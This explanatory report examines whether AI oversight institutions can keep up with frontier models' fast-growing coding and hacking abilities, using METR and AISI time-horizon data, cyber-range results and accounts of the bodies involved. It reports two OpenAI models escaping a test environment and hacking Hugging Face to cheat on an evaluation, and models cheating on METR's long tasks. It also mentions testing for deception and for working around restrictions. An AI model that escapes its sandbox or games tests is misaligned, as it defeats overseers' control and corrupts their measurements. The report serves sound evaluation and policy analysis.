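# Whether AI governance institutions can keep pace with coding and cybersecurity capabilities in frontier models

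## Frontier models and the institutions that oversee them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train them on large amounts of text and computer code. A single model can summarise a contract, explain a proof and write a program. In the past few years, these models have become much better at writing software and at finding and exploiting security flaws in it, which used to require skilled specialists.

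Company safety teams and boards, independent testing organisations, government institutes, legislatures and agencies oversee the development of frontier models. A round of testing takes weeks, a company policy can take months to revise and a law can take years, while a leading model may stay ahead for only a couple of months. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards as "a critical challenge" in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If slow procedures explain most of that gap, better procedures could close it, but it may persist however well the institutions are run.

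### Models and agents

Claude Opus 4.6 was two months old when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that broadly outperformed it, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Six months later, Anthropic was offering security professionals a successor, Mythos 5.1. A rule that names a particular model goes out of date with it, so company policies and government orders tend to describe abilities instead.

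On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns its output into actions. *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole's 2026 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the "harness" built around it, the environment in which it runs, and the outside tools it can use. The harness passes the model a task, the model writes a command, the environment runs the command, and the harness returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent can therefore write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the mistake without human help.

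Meserole points out that the layers also fail differently. Nobody can reliably predict what a model and its harness will do, but engineers can put fixed limits on the environment and the tools, for instance by cutting off network access. Much of an agent's practical security depends on those limits.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is a working way to do so. An attack requires both finding a vulnerability and building an exploit, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats as separate skills. For example, if a program mishandles its memory when it reads a malformed file, the first skill is noticing the mistake. The second is working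 out an input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run code of the attacker's choice.

Two of Mythos Preview's findings illustrate the distinction. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found several vulnerabilities and combined them to give someone with an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. Flaws like these, which the software's own developers don't know about, are called zero-days. The maintainers of both systems have now fixed them with patches, or corrected code, but each machine remains vulnerable until its user installs the patch.

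An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In cybersecurity, the simplest kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, which requires breaking into a deliberately weak system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. A harder kind simulates a whole attack, with many steps that must succeed in order. The British government's AI Security Institute ran both kinds on Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The institute has tracked these abilities since 2023 and has had to build harder tests over that time.

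Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, which comes closer to measuring danger than testing the model alone. Behavioural evaluations test for conduct such as deceiving users or working around restrictions, and a model can do badly on these even if it does well on tests of skill.

### Why coding and hacking ability rise together

Training that makes a model better at fixing bugs should also make it better at finding vulnerabilities, because the two tasks involve nearly the same steps. A programmer or an attacker reads unfamiliar code, works out how it handles unexpected inputs, changes something, runs the program and looks at the result. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its coding and reasoning skills and its capacity to act as an agent.

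That is a developer's account of its own model, but the test results fit it. Mythos Preview scored 93% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and, according to Meserole, was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of hacking problems. One model's scores can't establish whether its coding ability produced its hacking ability or the reverse. The pattern does extend beyond this model, though. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists both coding and cyberattacks among the tasks on which frontier models have improved especially fast.

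The same ability also helps defenders. A model that finds flaws can search a company's own software before an attacker does, then draft and test patches. It can also sort through security alerts, or rewrite old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of memory error. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on speed. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, repair it, check that the repair breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. CSIS warns that defenders who keep to human-speed routines will fall behind attackers.

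This overlap complicates oversight. If hacking skill grows out of general coding skill, leaving security material out of a model's training will remove only part of the hacking skill. Developers can still control who uses the model and block dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic does both. It first gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, and it now runs a verification programme with three tiers of access, in which vetted security professionals get models with fewer blocks. Neither control works for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove its restrictions and the developer cannot recall it.

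### Internal deployment and public release

AI companies deploy their models internally before releasing them to the public. They use the models for testing and for ordinary work such as writing code and running experiments. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says this period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A restricted release falls between internal deployment and public release, giving access to only a small set of companies. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to do the same with a similar model.

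Much oversight of AI is tied to public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues that this timing does not suit AI, because a model used only inside a company could still be stolen, misused by staff or act harmfully on its own. The timing makes more sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, gives a commercial reason to expect more internal use. Companies can assign their best models to AI research, where labour is scarcest, so they may keep those models in-house for a long time, possibly permanently.

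In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a hacking test. One model was already public, but the more capable one had not been released at all, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). A check at the point of public release would have come too late for the unreleased model.

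### Who does the overseeing

Oversight starts inside the companies. Safety teams test models and recommend safeguards, executives decide on release, and a board of directors oversees the executives. A safety framework is meant to coordinate their work. It is a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what these frameworks usually contain, including when to run evaluations, who is accountable, and the conditions under which the company would halt a release or stop developing a model.

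Twelve companies published such frameworks in 2025, though the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), a summary of work by independent experts, describes implementation as mixed. Each company interprets its own framework and can rewrite it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-supported nonprofit that Meserole directs. The Forum runs a channel through which they share information about threats and worrying capabilities.

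Outside evaluators test models but are not part of the companies or a government. METR is best known for measuring time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, and Apollo Research for studying whether models deceive the people in charge of them. Apollo has also published a policy report on internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and examined the arguments for and against reading the European Union's AI Act as covering such deployment. Either group can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

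Government institutes have more standing, but they have less power than their names suggest. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since created similar bodies. The institute tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on goodwill, which was not enough in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back until US agencies had reviewed them. The British testers lost access for 17 days.

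The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a reform that NIST (2025) announced. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of "the era of super intelligence". By October 12, Reuters was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Older documents refer to the same body as CAISI.

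CAISSI is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the priorities. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political influence over its findings, while others think reporting to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. NIST is still taking public comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies, until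 February 22, 2027.

Only legislatures and the agencies that enforce their laws can make any of this an obligation. The US Congress can hold hearings, set budgets and pass statutes. States can legislate too, and a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and that OpenAI denies the accusation and says its own Preparedness Framework was ambiguously worded. The legal question therefore depends partly on the wording of that framework.

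Federal agencies have a role even where no statute gives them control over releases. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, authority to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also involves the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order's terms may not be read as a licensing requirement.

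### Main events of 2026

- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.
- June 2: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity.
- July 21: OpenAI discloses that two of its models hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- September 29: Leaders of major AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported.
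- November 3: Americans vote in midterm elections for the Congress that sits from January 2027.

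## How fast coding ability is growing

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of progress in coding. It measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks the model can complete. An ordinary test score stops being useful once models approach 100%, and a rise from 70% to 80% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. Hours of human work are easier to interpret, and they have no ceiling as long as someone can write longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical review of the method, the resulting chart helped start the push to slow AI development.

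### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds and a handful take 16 hours or more. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer automatically. Most of the 2026 figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to complete it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they are new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR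 had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

A model then attempts every task six times. Its success rate generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. Nguyen and Fithian write the curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

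Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task in human time. α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals 50%. The left-hand side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

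If a model has α = 5 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes, its 50% horizon is 2^8.33, or about 323 minutes (5.4 hours). Its 80% horizon is 2^6.02, or about 65 minutes, and the formula gives it a 70% chance of success on a two-hour task. These values are made up, but they come close to METR's results for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The gap between the two horizons shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The five-hour figure might be useful to someone who can check the work and try again, but the one-hour figure, or an even shorter one, is more relevant to someone who needs the work to be right the first time.

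A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. In the March 2025 paper, the points fell close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. The method doesn't force this result, because release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons. According to the programming blog emptysqua.re, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released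 in early 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old task set to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024 it was 89 days, though that figure is shaky because it is based on so few models.

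In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 hours but barely changed the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, gives a corrected doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. The ends of the interval correspond to fivefold and elevenfold growth, which is a wide range for planning a year ahead.

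| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
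| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The figures in the table are Metavert's reading of METR's data. A single release can give a misleading picture of growth. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 but raised the 80% horizon by less than half. Both horizons grew by a little under four times in the five months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

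On November 20, 2026, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented results on a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is within the earlier confidence interval. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the work-week figure is less certain than the horizons of an hour or two that METR measured in 2025.

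### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and predicted a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

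In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12 in March. By March 5, Cotra (2026) described her forecasts as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She doubted the exact number but accepted the direction, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives her new guess for the end of 2026 as over 100 hours.

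November's figure of about 40 hours, or a work week, is well above Cotra's January median but well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because of the new tasks. Still, applying the 129-day doubling time to Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours would have predicted about 35 hours a year later, which is close. Cotra knew that growth might have sped up, but she gave too much weight to the older, slower trend. A regulator who plans from a long-run average could easily make the same mistake.

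### How well the trend holds up

Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If METR's testers were all half as fast as they should be, every task would look twice as long and every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and cause the measured growth rate to differ from the true one.

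Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness, in the scale itself. They used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI models and compared that with how long it takes people. A task that takes people 30 minutes is only slightly harder for a model than one that takes them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the trend since 2023 starts inside this easier range. But that range can't explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every hundred days.

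The choice of tasks matters more than either of these. Replacing and adding tasks in January cut the estimated post-2023 doubling time by a fifth. Cheating also distorts results on the longest tasks. METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, according to Metavert. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the range as 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

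The growth appears to be real rather than a product of the measurement method, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three separate metrics. These metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on such problems by reinforcement learning, letting it try many times and rewarding successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

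### What a time horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only an hour or two for something that would take a person a full day.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and unwritten knowledge, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone who works an eight-hour day. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons for other kinds of work, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

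Cotra describes how a model's measured time horizon could understate its ability on very long tasks. Five people cannot usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a team normally divides a six-month software project into pieces of a few weeks or less. If agents can manage that division themselves, a model with an 80-hour horizon could make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

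### Messier work

Code that passes automatic tests may still be hard to read, lack documentation or break the project's conventions. METR found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. In METR's original paper, no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses this result to argue that people read too much into METR's chart. The models in that paper are now very old, so the 30% figure is of little use for judging current ability, but models still do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

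METR's November update included tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

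Hong (2026) describes a similar test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Epoch's work is mostly research and writing, so the result is better evidence about judgment than about coding.

OpenAI's data are more relevant because they cover tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference (running a finished model). The 46% figure implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, less than a tenth of the work week that METR measured.

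Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% reliability. According to Faisal, Naam puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Those projections may exaggerate the gap, because they convert a model's score on Epoch's index into METR hours rather than using METR's own measurements. But the gap is also large when measured directly. In April, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, already about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

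The size of the gap affects estimates of how capable models are today, and whether it is growing affects estimates of the doubling time. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks may have changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If staff hand over harder two-hour tasks as models improve, the success rate on two-hour tasks will understate the improvement.

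### How much of the companies' code AI writes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that share is a poor guide to ability. It counts a routine edit the same as a difficult piece of design, and a person may have decided what the code should do and fixed it afterwards. Figures on how researchers use their agents are more informative. In mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June, according to 龙's summary of the company's data on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did. Their output grew most in research and infrastructure code. Deciding what to work on, or whether to stop, remained a very small part of it.

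OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also tracks lines of code and experiments. More code does not necessarily mean faster research, and METR has begun to measure research speed directly. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is a large gain from changing models, but it comes from one small study of a task with an easily measured result.

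At Anthropic, the effect may already show in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), summarising METR's investigation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that capabilities there improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would require AI to make researchers roughly ten times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI labour can't replace, and because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).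 If the finding is right, the doubling time could get shorter still.

### How much of the growth rate survives

The estimated doubling time of about four months holds up well for coding tasks with a clear test of success. It hardly changes when the human times are treated differently, a new set of longer tasks gave a similar figure, and growth was at least as fast after models had moved past the easy part of the scale. The estimates of the horizons themselves, in hours, are much less reliable.

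The evidence suggests that AI's ability to do ordinary software work is growing rapidly, but it doesn't establish a rate. Real-world horizons seem to be ten to 40 times shorter than the benchmark suggests. If that ratio stayed constant, horizons on messy work would trail the benchmark by 12 to 19 months at the current pace and would double just as quickly. If Naam is right that the ratio is increasing, horizons on messy work are growing more slowly, but nobody has measured how much more slowly. Much cyberattack work belongs with the checkable tasks, because running an exploit shows whether it works.

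## How fast cyberattack ability is growing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in much the same way that METR measures coding ability, and it has found similar growth. But its figures come from isolated exercises, and a model that solves those may be unable to combine them into a complete attack. A model that can attack an undefended network may still fail against working defences. Even a model that beats the defences causes harm at scale only if attackers can obtain it and use it faster than defenders respond. There is plenty of evidence about how models perform on isolated tasks, but much less about harm at scale.

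### What AISI's cyber time horizon measures

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses tasks in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its original code). AISI calls them narrow because they are self-contained and cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tasks' four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years of experience. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

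AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, while METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, so it stays within the range of the available tasks for longer as models improve. A high threshold also suits hacking, because the steps of an attack depend on one another. If an attack has ten steps and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attack works about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per step, it works about once in nine. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which improves their odds, but reliability on single steps still matters a great deal.

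AISI's other main choice is to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit low so that old and new models can be compared, and because recent models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

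The limit makes the horizons underestimate what a determined user could achieve, because how dangerous a model is depends partly on how much its user will spend. In a separate study of 291 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. At the growth rate that study measured, new models would have taken about ten months to deliver the same improvement.

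### The doubling time

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* published the same figure for the fastest-improving areas it tracked. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). That change raises the horizon's growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

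Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the results were an isolated break from the trends or the start of faster growth. Both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, so AISI could not put a firm upper limit on their time horizons.

AISI recalculated the February doubling time leaving out each model in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but the check didn't test the choice of tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long humans take to complete them. The estimate also fell from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter, a change several times larger than the range in the check, so anyone planning around the newer figure should expect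 it to change again.

METR's data on software tasks show a similar growth rate. AISI calculated from these data that the length of tasks models can complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.2 months, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. The agreement is useful, but the two measures overlap because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity.

Apart from AISI's own November figure, estimates of the recent doubling time range from about four to six months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) cites a June 2025 study that applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The study that The Decoder covered put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

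### Whether 2026 brought a jump

Meserole told Congress in June that the new models' hacking skills followed the existing trend and should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored slightly lower, at about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored slightly higher, at 93%. Meserole described a similar trend in the discovery of real vulnerabilities. An AI system found one in a widely used database in the summer of 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August.

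This account and AISI's finding that two models substantially exceeded its trends conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different measurements. SWE-bench scores are now so close to 100% that they would hide a large jump. METR's time horizons would show one, but they support Meserole on software, because adding Mythos Preview to the data only shortened AISI's estimate of their doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. The break from the trend appears in the hacking results. Meserole's testimony also came before the autumn's models, whose results led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

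### Isolated tasks

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. In a later evaluation, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4, released in March, averaged 52.4%. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so that gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. The 19-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much larger and more likely to reflect a real difference in ability.

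OpenAI's next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, went further, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model's training data may have included published accounts of them. The 39.0% score better predicts how the model would do on a flaw that nobody has written about yet, and it is high enough to matter to an attacker who can try many flaws.

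### Attacks on undefended networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build for people or models to attack safely. AISI's first two ranges contain deliberate vulnerabilities arranged in a sequence, and the model starts with access to the network. To finish, it has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over many hours. Isolated tasks barely test these skills.

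The Last Ones, a cyber range, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on its narrow tasks. One such attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

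Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, becoming the first model to finish both. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, so 3 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But they show that the models can finish the attack, which matters more than the exact rate when an attacker can keep trying.

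These results came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested, which had never completed Cooling Tower. Both versions had the same name. An evaluation can therefore go out of date without a new release to prompt a retest.

By summer, the ability had begun to spread beyond the leading companies. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

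These ranges had no defensive software and no defenders watching the network. Models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack that a real security team would notice within minutes could still earn full marks. AISI's results show that the models can carry out a long attack from start to finish, but they are weak evidence that the models could do so against a well-defended organisation.

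### Defended networks

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to get closer to those conditions. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines. AISI planted no route to the target. It told each model to gain administrative control of the research section and left the model to work out how.

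On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in that title is well below the model's median, which Zorz gives as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429, so the newer model needed a little over a third of the time and about 40% of the money.

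The range was better protected than its predecessors, but several conditions made the attack easier. It had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

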